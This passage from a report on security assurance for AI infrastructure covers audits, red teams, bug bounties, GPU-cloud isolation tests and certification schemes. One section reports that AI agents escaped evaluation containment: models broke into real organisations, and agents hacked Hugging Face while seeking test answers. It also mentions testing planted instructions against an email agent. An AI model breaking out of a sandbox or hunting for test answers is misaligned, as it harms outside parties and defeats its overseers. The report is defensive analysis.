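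People who know both machine learning and security were rare a few years ago, and may still be. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 people who worked with machine learning. In the survey, 82% of respondents reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% reported knowledge of security, and about 30% had both. Only 17.3% also knew about adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models. The sample probably overstates what practitioners knew, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and some people declined to take part because they felt they didn't know enough. Many engineers have had reason to learn about security since then, but it is unclear how many did.

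The same survey found that participants who knew more about attacks on models worried more about them, though worry may have led some to learn more. An employee who has never heard of an attack is unlikely to put it in a test plan. Participants also tended to confuse security (protection from attackers) with safety (protection from unintended failures). An engineer who confuses the two may measure the accuracy of the insurer's model when asked to check its security.

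### What the training consists of

The insurer's two security employees already know about accounts, patches and firewalls. They would need to learn how Slurm or Kubernetes decides who can run which job, how to test whether a program can escape its container, which model file formats can carry instructions, and where copies of the weights accumulate. They would also need to learn how to list everything an agent is allowed to do, and enough statistics to plan repeated trials of a planted instruction.

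The data scientists need a shorter, different course. It should teach them why a key doesn't belong in a notebook, why a trial interface needs a login from its first day, and whom to tell when they copy the model. This course might do more good than the other one, because many of the exposed services that Intruder found had no login, and preventing that doesn't take a security specialist.

How much further the training should go depends on which layers an organisation controls. The insurer's staff cannot access the processors' firmware or the fast network's switches, so training them on either would waste money. A GPU cloud's own engineers need training on both, because they have to test the isolation between customers.

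People also need practice, which lets an employer measure their skill. The insurer could rent eight processors for a weekend, have one employee plant 20 flaws in the copy, and let another look for them. If the searcher finds 12, the observed rate is 60%, but with so few flaws, a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81% would fit the result. The exercise probably also overstates skill, because a colleague can only plant kinds of flaw that he or she has heard of, but it is still better evidence than a certificate of attendance.

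There may be no good course to buy for the unusual layers, because there are no agreed procedures to teach. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among the field's priorities. They ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming of AI systems and their supporting infrastructure second for cost-effectiveness. Given these high rankings, they were probably dissatisfied with what exists.

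Their paper discloses a conflict of interest at length. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and auditing to AI developers, and the paper's recommendations could expand that market. Irregular's researchers also helped to design the interviews and the workshop. RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, arranged a review by people with no financial interest and asked them to look for this kind of influence. The exact ranks still deserve some suspicion, but the finding that there are no agreed procedures doesn't, because Guo and Tomlinson, who have no commercial interest, came to the same view in their NIST draft.

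Training doesn't let staff inspect equipment that belongs to another company. The insurer's staff can ask the cloud company for evidence, but most firms don't do even that. In the Breaches Survey, 15% of businesses had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 48% of large ones had. Training also doesn't give a small team more hours. A team of two still takes holidays, and interviewees with small teams told DSIT that they valued outside providers partly because those providers had staff working at night.

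### Internal audit

Many large organisations, and most insurers, have an internal audit department. Its members are employees, but they don't run the systems they examine. Its head reports to the board, usually through a committee of directors who don't manage the company day to day. The head of IT therefore can't cut the auditors' budget, delete a finding from their report or decide which of them gets promoted.

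A security team that tests its own controls does a different job from an internal auditor. Suppose the insurer's security team rules that only three people may hold administrator accounts on the rented machines, and checks the list every month. This will catch most forgotten accounts. An internal auditor would look at the records for, say, four months out of twelve to see whether the check took place, and would ask what happened when the team found a fourth name and whether the list includes every machine. If the team has been checking the office network for two years and never added the rented cluster, its monthly check will find nothing wrong each time. The team made an honest assumption at the start, and nobody on the team has a reason to go back to it.

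The difference in reporting lines matters most when the news is bad. A security manager who finds that the claims files have been open for a year may be the person who should have closed them, and may report to the executive who launched the claims application. The manager may still disclose the problem, but an internal auditor has less to lose by doing so and a direct route to people who want to know.

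Internal auditors have weaknesses of their own, most obviously a lack of technical knowledge. An auditor who has never used a scheduler can confirm that somebody reviewed the access list without being able to tell whether the list was correct. Internal auditors are also short of time. A company of 400 people might have two or three auditors to cover its finances, its sales and everything else, and they could take years to get to the AI cluster. They are also less independent than they look from inside the company. If the whole board has promised investors a quick move to AI, a report recommending a halt will be as unwelcome to the board as to anyone else.

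Ipsos asked firms that had done a vulnerability audit, by employees or contractors, what it included. The audit covered whether the firm had a cybersecurity strategy in 77% of cases, whether all board members took part in discussions of cybersecurity in 65%, and whether cybersecurity was part of the organisation's wider governance in 62%. Ipsos listed only those three topics, so the answers don't show how many auditors also examined a server. An auditor who covered only those topics could find no fault with the insurer even though seven people held accounts meant for three.

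Small firms without an internal audit department can still apply its principle by having one security employee set up a system and another check it. The check is only weakly independent, because the two share a manager and probably many assumptions, but it is free and will at least catch careless mistakes.

### In-house red teams

Microsoft and a few other large technology companies employ permanent red teams for AI. A permanent team has time that contractors lack. It can spend months on one target, reuse its tools across operations, retry attacks after a repair, and test unannounced products that the company wouldn't want to show outsiders.

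An internal red team also learns things about the defenders that a real attacker wouldn't know, such as when alarms are switched off for maintenance, and this makes its tests less realistic. Team members can try to ignore what they know, with mixed success. Over time they may also settle into favourite methods, so the defenders become good at detecting their colleagues but not necessarily other attackers. Rotating staff through the team helps with both problems.

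When a company publishes an account of such work, the number of operations is little guide to the security of its infrastructure, because many may have been attempts to make a model misbehave that didn't involve testing the servers. Readers need to know where the testers started (as a customer, as an employee or inside a container), which machines they reached, and whether the defenders noticed. It would also help to know whether anyone tried to copy the weights, and how much data got out before an alarm went off.

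In a kind of exercise that hardly existed a few years ago, testers work out how an AI system could attack the machines that host it. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked this exercise fifth for cost-effectiveness. An in-house team has an advantage here, because it can use the company's strongest unreleased models and knows what access they have. It is at a disadvantage in imitating foreign intelligence services, because without classified intelligence about attackers it has to guess at their methods. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share such intelligence with AI developers, because threats from states exceed what any single company can address alone.

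### Does self-assessment flatter?

Self-assessments may be too favourable because people who built a system tend to think it works, and a low score may cost them a bonus or a contract. DSIT warns that organisations may give answers that reflect well on them, but adds that it has no direct evidence that they do.

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that a firm has basic controls in five areas, and its higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, includes a technical assessment by outsiders. In the Breaches Survey, 24% of businesses said they had controls in all five areas, but only 5% reported holding the basic certificate and 2% the higher one. Among large businesses the figures were 70%, 35% and 12%. DSIT concludes that some firms, especially the larger ones, may already meet the standard without seeking the certificate. Most businesses haven't heard of the scheme, which supports this explanation.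 It is also possible that most of the 24% overestimate their controls. The survey can't settle the question, because no outsider has tested the firms that say they have the controls but lack the certificate.

Measuring how often owners overstate their security would take two scores for the same system, one from its owners and one from outsiders. American defence contractors come closest to providing both, because a government scheme has many of them score their own security, and outsiders sometimes score them again. The US Justice Department has reached settlements with contractors that it accused of overstating how secure they were. These cases show that self-assessments can be badly wrong, but not how often. Investigators look at contractors flagged by a whistle-blower or a failed inspection, so every settlement will involve an inflated claim whether 5% of contractors inflate their scores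 or 95% do. A government could measure the rate by picking a few hundred contractors at random, sending in assessors and publishing both sets of scores without the names.

Staff may score their own security higher than an outside assessor does for reasons other than vanity. Suppose the insurer's staff mark 46 of 50 requirements as satisfied, and an outside assessor agrees with only 31 of those 46. Six of the 15 disagreements might concern the cloud company's equipment, where the staff assumed the requirements were met and the assessor, following Ross and Pillitteri, recorded "other than satisfied" for lack of evidence. Another five might be rules that are written down and applied on the office network but not on the rented machines. The remaining four might be poor controls that the staff rated too generously. Urging the staff to be more honest would help with those four, but for the other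 eleven they need clearer instructions about scope and about what to do when they don't know whether a requirement is met.

In-house staff can correct some of the overly favorable marks with little effort. The first step is to require evidence for each item marked as satisfied, such as a screenshot, a log entry or the name of the person who tested it. The next is to have somebody from another department recheck a random sample. If 15 of the 46 marks are wrong, rechecking ten at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one error. If only four are wrong, the chance falls to about 64%. A single error in the sample is reason enough to redo the list.

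Both figures are based on the assumption that the second person recognises an error on seeing it, which is fair for a missing login or an extra administrator. But if nobody at the insurer knows that the serving software writes the console key to a file at every restart, a colleague who repeats the check will also mark the item as satisfied, and their agreement will make them both more confident in the wrong result.

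## What do outside testers find that insiders miss?

The main argument for hiring outside testers is that they can bring experience that nobody on the staff has. For example, a tester who has worked with the same serving software at other companies may know that it writes keys to its settings file, and will check there early. Most of the evidence comes from bug bounties, in which an organisation invites strangers to look for security flaws and pays for each valid one they report. Companies usually keep penetration-test reports confidential, but researchers can count the payments that bounty programmes record.

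### What bounty hunters found

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190. Both companies also had employees looking for flaws, yet bounty hunters found 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

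The researchers also compared bounty hunters with salaried staff, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*. They estimated that one employee on a browser security team cost around $500 a day, while bounties cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox. For roughly the price of one employee, Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in released versions of Chrome, while its most productive internal researcher found 263.

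The daily figures in that comparison cover only the rewards. They leave out the work of employees who read and checked the reports, and the unpaid work of hunters who found nothing. Most people who earned a reward earned only one. The records also exclude flaws that employees fixed before release, because outsiders had no chance to report them. The study therefore shows that outsiders find flaws that a good internal team has missed, at a low price per flaw, but it can't show which group is better at finding them. Finifter and his co-authors expected bounties to work best for high-profile software, and Chrome fits that description much better than the insurer's claims application does.

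The US Department of Defense ran a similar experiment, called Hack the Pentagon, on its own websites in the spring of 2016. It drew 1,410 participants and 1,189 reports, according to a Department of Defense document. The first report arrived 13 minutes after the start. Officials accepted 138 of the reports as valid and unique. The government's own digital service, USDS, says in *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* that the department's previous penetration tests had missed all 138 flaws.

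The earlier testers were probably outsiders too. *'Hack the Pentagon' program reveals 138 security flaws* (2016) quotes Ash Carter, then Defense Secretary, as saying that hiring an outside firm for a security audit "is what we usually do". If so, the experiment mostly compared many testers with a few, rather than outsiders with insiders. Carter also said that a firm would have charged more than $1 million, whereas the whole programme cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers. The larger figure is the department's own estimate for work it never bought. The hackers tested only five public websites, so the result is weak evidence about internal networks, which the department would have been unlikely to open to 1,410 strangers.

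### Why numbers matter

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) measured how the number of researchers affects the number of flaws found. They used reward records from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations. The number of flaws found in a programme grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10. By that formula, a programme that doubles its researchers can expect to find about 2.14 times as many flaws.

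Individual researchers soon run out of flaws to find in any one programme. On the fitted curves, a researcher's chance of finding a tenth flaw is about 1.4% of the chance of finding a first. Total rewards grow with each find, but too slowly to make up for this, so the expected payoff at the tenth is about a third of that at the first. The rate of discoveries also falls over a programme's life, roughly as time to the power −0.4, so a typical programme gets about 40% as many in its tenth week as in its first.

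Maillart and colleagues explain these results by supposing that researchers each have their own skills and way of thinking. Once a researcher has found the flaws those skills can reveal, the next flaw is much harder for that person to find but may be easy for someone else. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to spend money on recruiting new researchers instead of keeping those who have already done well.

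The advice is plausible, but the evidence for the exponent is weaker than it looks. The records cover rewards, so people who searched and found nothing may be missing, which would make each additional researcher look more productive. Well-known companies may also attract more researchers and have more code to search. A safer conclusion is that additional weeks from the same tester quickly become useless, while additional testers don't.

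Testers also vary in ability. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), a security consultancy's analysis of data from HackerOne and Facebook, found that the 7% of participants who had reported ten or more flaws each collected 1,622 of the 4,145 bounties, or 39%. The insurer can't recruit a crowd, so it has to care which individuals a consulting firm sends. It will probably learn more by asking what those people have found on similar systems than by relying on the firm's reputation.

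Crowds of outside testers also create work. In the Pentagon experiment, 88% of the reports were invalid or duplicates. HackerOne sorted them, a job that the Department of Defense document says normally takes hundreds of hours. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) now requires researchers to supply a simple, reproducible test case to earn a reward, so that employees spend less time on theoretical problems. Two security employees at the insurer could easily spend their whole week answering reports from outsiders.

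### What testers found at GPU clouds

Evidence about AI infrastructure itself is newer and much less systematic. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, rates GPU clouds in a series called ClusterMAX. Between April and July 2026, its staff tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the security results ("neocloud" is an industry name for a GPU cloud).

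Each provider gave the testers a cluster to examine from a customer's position. They compared its software with the minimum versions recommended in suppliers' security notices, then checked whether they could see or reach anything that belonged to other customers. They also interviewed providers and users about how the systems were designed. The testers used only mistakes in settings and software flaws that were already public, some for more than three years, and invented no new attacks.

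The table gives the main findings by layer, each from at least one cluster.

| Layer | What the testers found | Where they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network | Wrong security keys let them list 532 machine names and endpoints, including other customers' | After listing the names |
| Containers | A flaw that NVIDIA had already fixed let a test program take over the machine hosting it | Inside a virtual machine, which they didn't try to leave |
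| Kubernetes | Customers shared management software that was more than two years out of date, so one customer could run code in another's account | They attacked only a second account of their own |
| Monitoring | One key could read measurements from every customer | After checking what the key returned |
| Network cards | The small computer built into the card was reachable from the customer's side | After confirming that the link existed |

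The monitoring case shows how staff can miss a flaw like this even when it is in plain view. The provider's dashboard showed each customer only their own measurements, but it used a key that could fetch every customer's. Nanos and colleagues used the key and saw activity at banks, telephone companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

The provider's engineers may have looked at that dashboard every day. They were allowed to see every customer, so other companies' names would not have surprised them. A customer who sees one unfamiliar name knows at once that something is wrong. The customer's view may be the most useful thing an outsider brings to a GPU cloud, and it doesn't require much skill. The provider's staff could get it too by logging in as an ordinary customer.

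Every provider that supplied a cluster received the findings, with instructions for repeating the test and fixing the fault. Within a week, one provider had fixed an exposure that involved the intelligence agency, while another needed repeated reminders over a few months to fix the Kubernetes fault in the table. When providers were slow, silent or, in the testers' words, "directly confrontational", SemiAnalysis told their customers, prospective customers and investors. SemiAnalysis says every provider confirmed a repair in writing or let the testers verify one before a 90-day deadline.

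These results have several weaknesses as evidence. Nanos and colleagues don't give the number of providers that failed each check, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. They name Microsoft's Azure for a processor driver older than the recommended minimum, but they name no provider for any of the serious faults. Without names, no one outside SemiAnalysis can repeat the tests or ask the providers for their side, and no independent laboratory has checked the findings. SemiAnalysis also sells research about this industry and gains readers from alarming results.

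The sample could be misleading in either direction. Providers knew that a rating firm would examine the clusters, so most presumably supplied good ones. But one provider said a network key was missing because it had rushed to hand over machines before they had finished their normal preparation. The testers could not tell whether that provider's paying customers had the same fault.

vCluster, which makes the software involved in the Kubernetes case, had a reason to object to the findings but provides some corroboration. Its *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) repeats the findings without disputing any of them and blames the provider for configuring the software against vCluster's written advice. vCluster designed the shared arrangement for departments within one company, which can tolerate weaker separation, and tells GPU clouds to give each customer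 separate machines. SemiAnalysis had told vCluster about the case before publication and brought it in to help the provider.

vCluster also sells software for the separate-machine arrangement it recommends, so the reply is partly an advertisement. It still makes a case against the view that only specialists can find such faults. vCluster calls the mistakes "as ordinary as it gets": old software, network rules that nobody enforced and a management service open to the internet. An employee with the manual and a free afternoon could have found most of them. Why nobody did is unclear, though vCluster points out that many operators are designing isolation for the first time while trying to get their processors earning money quickly.

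### Flaws in software that everyone shares

Some flaws are in products that thousands of organisations use, and an outsider who finds one helps all of them. In 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found the container flaw in the table. The flaw was in NVIDIA software that lets containers use a GPU, and a specially built container could exploit it to take control of the machine it ran on. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, but when Nanos and colleagues tried the attack in 2026, it still worked at several providers that had not updated their software.

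In a second case, according to Nanos and colleagues, a researcher who calls himself Mr. Bruh showed AMD, NVIDIA's main rival, how an attacker could run code on AMD systems. AMD then changed its bounty programme's rules to exclude that type of attack and refused to pay him $10,000. It also required him to keep the flaw secret for 124 days, when 90 is standard. AMD may have had reasons that this account leaves out. But researchers who expect such treatment have less incentive to report flaws they find, and some may sell them to someone else.

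Smaller GPU clouds give outside researchers little encouragement to report security flaws. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all pay bounties, and Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the worst flaws in their clouds. Among the smaller GPU clouds, Nanos and colleagues know of only one, Together, that runs a paid programme. The rest publish a contact address at best. An outsider who found a leak between customers at one of them would not be paid for reporting it, and might reasonably worry about being accused of breaking in.

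### Why two teams find different flaws

Even with the same tools and equal skill, outside testers and employees would spend their hours differently. Outsiders start with whatever they can reach and look first for the kind of mistake they found at their last client. They may skip an odd nightly script because they have only three days left. Employees start with the settings files and the list of administrators, and they know which system they have been worrying about. They may skip the serving software because a trusted colleague installed it.

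Since the teams find different flaws, an organisation can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch carry marks.

Suppose the insurer's staff find 24 flaws and the outsiders, working separately on the same system, find 18. Nine are on both lists. The staff therefore found half of the outsiders' 18. If they found half of everything, their 24 flaws are half of the total, and the total is 48. In general, for lists of *a* and *b* flaws with *m* in common:

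total ≈ *a* × *b* / *m* = 24 × 18 / 9 = 48

Together the teams found 24 + 18 − 9 = 33 different flaws, which leaves about 15 that neither found.

This estimate depends heavily on how many flaws the two lists share, and that number could vary by two or three through ordinary luck. If they shared 12, the estimate would be 36 flaws in all, with 6 not yet found. If they shared 6, it would be 72 in all, with 36 not yet found. The insurer should therefore treat the 15 as a sign that a fair number remain, not as a count.

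The formula also assumes that each team's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. Shared tools break this assumption. Suppose both teams ran the same scanner, and it found five of the nine flaws they had in common. The scanner always finds those five, so they aren't evidence of how thoroughly the people searched. Without them, the staff found 19 flaws by hand and the outsiders found 13, with 4 in common. The estimate for flaws of this kind is 19 × 13 / 4, or about 62. Adding back the scanner's five gives 67, so about 34 remain unfound, more than twice the first answer.

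Shared habits have the same effect. If both teams took the same courses and learned the same list of common mistakes, they will find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, and this overlap will make the system look almost free of flaws. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither team could have found. The insurer's figure, for example, doesn't cover the cloud company's firmware, because neither team was allowed to test it.

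The estimate can also be too high. If the insurer tells the outsiders to concentrate on the serving software because its staff have already covered the accounts, the two teams will find few of the same flaws. If the staff repair their 24 flaws before the outsiders arrive, there will be no overlap and the formula will fail. A usable estimate requires both teams to test the same version of the system, without seeing each other's lists and before anyone repairs anything, except for flaws too dangerous to leave. Someone then has to decide which entries on the two lists describe the same flaw. This can be difficult, because one team might write "outdated library" and the other "claims files readable from the serving machine" about the same problem.

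Few organisations will want to delay repairs to produce a statistic. The insurer could do it once, over two weeks, on a rented copy of its cluster that holds no real claims, while its staff go on repairing the live system.

### What outsiders cost

Outside testers charge a fee, and good ones are hard to find at any price. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023), based on interviews with twelve professional testers, describes a chronic shortage of testers that keeps software from getting enough security testing. Twelve interviews can't measure a shortage, but the skill gaps DSIT found at British businesses suggest that many firms want the same few people.

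Outside testers' visits are short. If the insurer hires a firm for ten days a year, the testers see its cluster on about one working day in 25. Because they are new to the system, they spend part of each visit learning it and can misjudge what they see. SemiAnalysis's testers might have misjudged the hurriedly prepared cluster if the provider hadn't explained it.

Hiring the same firm every year saves the time new testers would spend learning the system. But if Maillart and colleagues are right, the same people will find less each time. The insurer could keep the firm but ask for different testers, who can read their predecessors' notes. This helps only if the new testers don't just repeat the old tests.

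Outside testers also see secrets, sometimes those of people who never hired them. The shared monitoring key revealed the activity of banks that were the provider's customers, and presumably nobody had asked them whether a research firm could look. The Pentagon reduced this risk by arranging background checks on participants and limiting them to public systems that held little of value. The insurer can give its testers invented claims files and accounts that expire on the last day of the test, and require the firm to delete its copies of the report by an agreed date.

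An outside firm also has its own interests. SemiAnalysis's decision to inform investors probably sped up some repairs, but a provider that admits such testers has less control over who hears the results. In April 2026, the marketing team of a provider tested the year before twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a sentence about machines visible to other customers. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence and corrected one wrong date. The contract for a paid assessment should settle these questions, including what the testers may do if the client ignores a serious flaw that endangers other people.

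### When the test itself escapes

Testers can also cause incidents, and AI companies had several in 2026. On 11 August, Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, linked incidents at three laboratories to Irregular, the contractor whose employees co-wrote Gekker and colleagues' paper, though only as a vendor the incidents "reportedly" had in common. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

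These cases involved the same contractor, but that doesn't establish that the contractor was at fault in any of them. In such a test, the contractor may build the practice targets, the laboratory supplies the model and decides what it can reach, and either may run the machines. Internet access can be left open because each assumes that the other has closed it off.

Laboratories can make the same mistake without a contractor. Nanos and colleagues recount how OpenAI's agents got out of the company's research environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for the answers to a test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on 13 July, about a week before OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

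An AI model under test may not obey the agreed scope as a human tester can, so the organisation also needs containment, a technical barrier that stops the test from reaching anything else even if the model tries. Scope and containment need separate checks. Before the test, somebody who didn't build the environment should try to connect from inside it to an outside machine the organisation owns, and the attempt should fail. During the test, somebody needs to watch outgoing traffic and have the authority to stop everything. The Pentagon arranged something similar for human hackers in 2016, with daily calls and an agreed procedure for responding to activity outside the permitted systems.

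Even a company as small as the insurer needs to contain its security tests. Suppose it hires a contractor to send its email agent the 149 planted instructions described earlier. If one succeeds, the agent will send a file to whatever address the instruction names. The file should therefore be a dummy, the address should belong to the insurer, and the mail server should block the agent's messages to any other address until the test is over.

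When several companies rely on the same contractor, it will probably reuse its environments and methods, because building new ones for each client is expensive. A mistake in one environment can then affect every client, and a type of flaw that the contractor's staff don't know to look for will go unnoticed at all of them.

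## When can an outside auditor's report be relied on?

Most outside assessments the insurer sees will be ones it didn't order. If it asks its cloud company how well customers are isolated from one another, the company is more likely to send a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate than to let the insurer's testers in. The insurer then has to judge machines it can't inspect from the work of an auditor the cloud company hired.

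### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2. According to TechInformed, the AICPA describes it as an examination of controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A control is a rule or mechanism meant to reduce a risk, such as a quarterly review of administrator accounts. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the audited company decides whether to add the other topics. Only an accounting firm may issue the report.

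The company's managers describe the system and its controls and claim that these meet the AICPA's criteria, and the auditor gives an opinion on that claim. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls, as of a single date, would work if people followed them. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether people followed them over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists each test with its result. For example, if the cloud company requires managers to review administrator accounts every quarter, a Type 1 auditor reads the rule, while a Type 2 auditor also asks for records of the reviews.

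A Type 2 report is much more useful than a Type 1 report, but only to someone who reads past the opinion. An auditor can give a clean opinion and still list exceptions, such as two of 25 sampled former employees keeping their accounts for nine days after leaving.

The biggest limit of an auditor's report is that the company writes the list of controls. The AICPA's criteria are general, and the auditor tests what the company says it does to meet them. A GPU cloud could list only the firewalls on its ordinary network and leave out the keys that separate customers on its fast network. The report would still look complete to a reader who didn't know that the fast network existed. A provider could therefore have a clean report and the same fault that let SemiAnalysis's testers list other customers' machines.

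The company can also leave out a supplier, such as the owner of the building or the storage system, in what accountants call a carve-out. The report normally lists duties for customers too, such as closing the accounts of their former staff, and the auditor's conclusion assumes that customers perform them.

Finally, the period an audit covers has always ended by the time anyone reads the report. If the auditor tested the cloud company's controls from January to December 2025 and the insurer reads the report in November 2026, the auditor has no evidence about the ten months in between. Companies often cover the gap with a "bridge letter", in which managers state that nothing important has changed, but the auditor doesn't check that statement.

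### What an ISO 27001 certificate covers

ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to find its security risks, decide what to do about them and check the results. A certification body, usually a commercial company, audits the organisation and issues the certificate. In most countries a national accreditation body supervises the certification bodies, but unaccredited firms can also sell certificates, so a customer needs to check who issued one.

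The certificate is a short document with the organisation's name, some dates and a statement of scope, but no test results. The scope might be the whole company or one office's customer support, and a customer who sees only a logo on a website can't tell which. The statement of applicability is more informative. In it the organisation goes through the standard's 93 possible controls and explains which it uses and why it left out the rest. Customers have to ask for it, and some companies refuse to share it.

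| | SOC 2 Type 1 | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | Accounting firm | Accounting firm | Certification body |
| What the issuer vouches for | Design of the listed controls | Design and operation of the listed controls | A management system that meets the standard |
| Time covered | One date | Usually three to twelve months, already past | Three years, with an audit at least once a year |
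| Evidence the reader gets | Description of the system | Description, tests, results and exceptions | Scope and dates |

Both schemes require the auditor to be independent. TechInformed reports that the AICPA wants accountants who do this work to be independent "in fact and appearance", and that IAF CertSearch, a public register of certificates, describes an independent audit as a condition of ISO 27001 certification. Neither scheme requires anyone to attack the system. An auditor may ask to see last year's penetration test, and a company that lists yearly penetration tests among its controls will have to produce one, but the auditor only checks that the test took place and that somebody dealt with the findings.

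### Is ISO 27001 unsuited to AI?

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and Britain whose employers use AI in their core business. One argued that nobody should use ISO 27001 for AI, calling it a point-in-time standard that doesn't address threats specific to AI and couldn't be updated to do so.

McCormack and colleagues conclude from interviews and the literature that assessments such as ISO 27001 are not seen as fit for purpose for AI, but their interview figures are less decisive. Two of the 15 participants doubted that current assessments of this kind are sufficient for AI, while three found existing security measures sufficient for at least some aspects of it. Both doubters worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, whereas two of the three satisfied participants had non-technical jobs, so the doubters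 may deserve more weight. But the researchers recruited all 15 through their own professional contacts, and interviews with so few people can provide arguments but can't show how common each view is.

The reply to the point-in-time argument is that ISO 27001 certifies a management process, which continues after the audit ends. McCormack and colleagues themselves describe the standard's cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting, which requires continuous monitoring and improvement. A company that follows it would add prompt injection to its list of risks when it gives a model access to email, even if the standard doesn't mention models. ISO also revised the standard in 2022, so the claim that nobody can update it is hard to defend.

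An insurer that wants to know whether a cloud company clears a processor's memory between customers can't rely on a security certificate alone. An auditor can confirm that the company has a procedure for finding risks, that it found this one, and that a named manager accepted it because the fix would slow down the machines. That may be enough to meet the certification standard. The certificate is evidence that the company considered security in an organised way, but the insurer would still have to ask what it decided.

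The participant's remark about timing also has some merit, because auditors visit about once a year and AI installations change faster than that. Three participants in McCormack and colleagues' study wanted real-time, technology-based assessments instead of ISO standards. Automation would replace only part of what an auditor does, though, because a machine can check every hour that a network key is in place but can't check whether managers take bad news seriously.

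Ten of the 15 interviewees also reported having to put blind faith in other companies' compliance, and this complaint is harder to answer. One pointed out that even people who visit a data centre and examine its systems have to trust the operator afterwards, so they can't promise their own clients that the supplier is secure.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In both schemes, the company being audited normally chooses and pays the auditor. Two of McCormack and colleagues' participants mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve their clients. Participants also described auditors discussing ISO 27001 findings with the company before writing the official report, so the company could respond before the findings were on record. Company staff were under pressure too, because their bonuses often depended on getting certified.

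The strength of the incentive depends on how much an auditor could lose by reporting a failure or by hiding it, and how likely each loss is. Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor who reports a serious failure has a one-in-three chance of losing a client worth $150,000 in future fees. Reporting the failure then costs the auditor $50,000 on average. Suppose also that a falsely clean report has a 1% chance of being discovered, and that discovery would cost the firm $2 million in lawsuits and lost business. Hiding the failure then costs $20,000 on average, so an auditor who cared only about money would pass the client.

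Most auditors presumably don't think like this, and professional rules and pride have some influence. But the market can have the same effect even if everyone is honest, because companies that want a quick, cheap certificate look for auditors who ask few questions, and those auditors win more business.

If lenient auditors grow enough, a certificate no longer helps customers identify careful companies and may even become a bad sign. Suppose that 60 of 100 GPU clouds are careful and 40 are careless. A strict auditor passes 54 of the careful ones and four of the careless ones, so 93% of certified companies are careful. A lenient auditor passes everybody, and the figure falls to 60%, the same as the share among all 100 clouds. If half of the careful companies are well known and stop getting certified, the certified group contains 30 careful companies and 40 careless ones, while every company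 without a certificate is careful. Economists call this adverse selection, and Benjamin Edelman has studied it in the trust seals that websites display.

Nobody has published figures showing how far this has gone for SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Getting them would require independently re-examining a random sample of certified companies, and no one has a strong reason to pay for that.

### The allegations against Delve

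In March 2026 the problem became a public dispute. Delve, a start-up that claims more than 1,700 customers, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits. The anonymous writer deepdelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company fabricated evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that then approved reports without real scrutiny, and skipped major requirements while telling clients that they complied fully. The writer also alleged that Delve's "US-based auditors" were certification mills in India.

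Delve denies this. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it issues no reports. It says its software collects information and gives auditors access to it, and independent licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. Customers can bring their own auditor or pick one from Delve's network. Delve attributes the similar wording of many reports to the fixed sets of controls that most such platforms use. It describes its pre-filled board minutes and policies as templates that customers must revise, not as evidence.

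A few days later, TechInformed reports, Delve offered customers free re-audits and independent penetration tests. On 3 April, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), Delve's founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". They accused the writer of mixing fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out of context.

The allegations remain unproven, and the accuser's anonymity makes them harder to assess. But Delve's own description of its process leaves open whether any of a report's conclusions are written before the tests. Delve says customers receive a draft report to edit, and "next" the licensed auditors test the controls. The draft may contain only the description of the system, which the audited company is supposed to write. A customer of one of these companies could ask the auditor which parts of the report existed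 when testing began.

The arrangement that Delve describes has a more general weakness, even if everyone in it is honest. A platform that recommends auditors to its customers can become those auditors' main source of work, and an auditor who fails too many of the customers may stop getting referrals. Under the usual arrangement, a strict auditor risks losing one client, but here the auditor might lose all the clients the platform would have sent.

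### LiteLLM, before and after recertification

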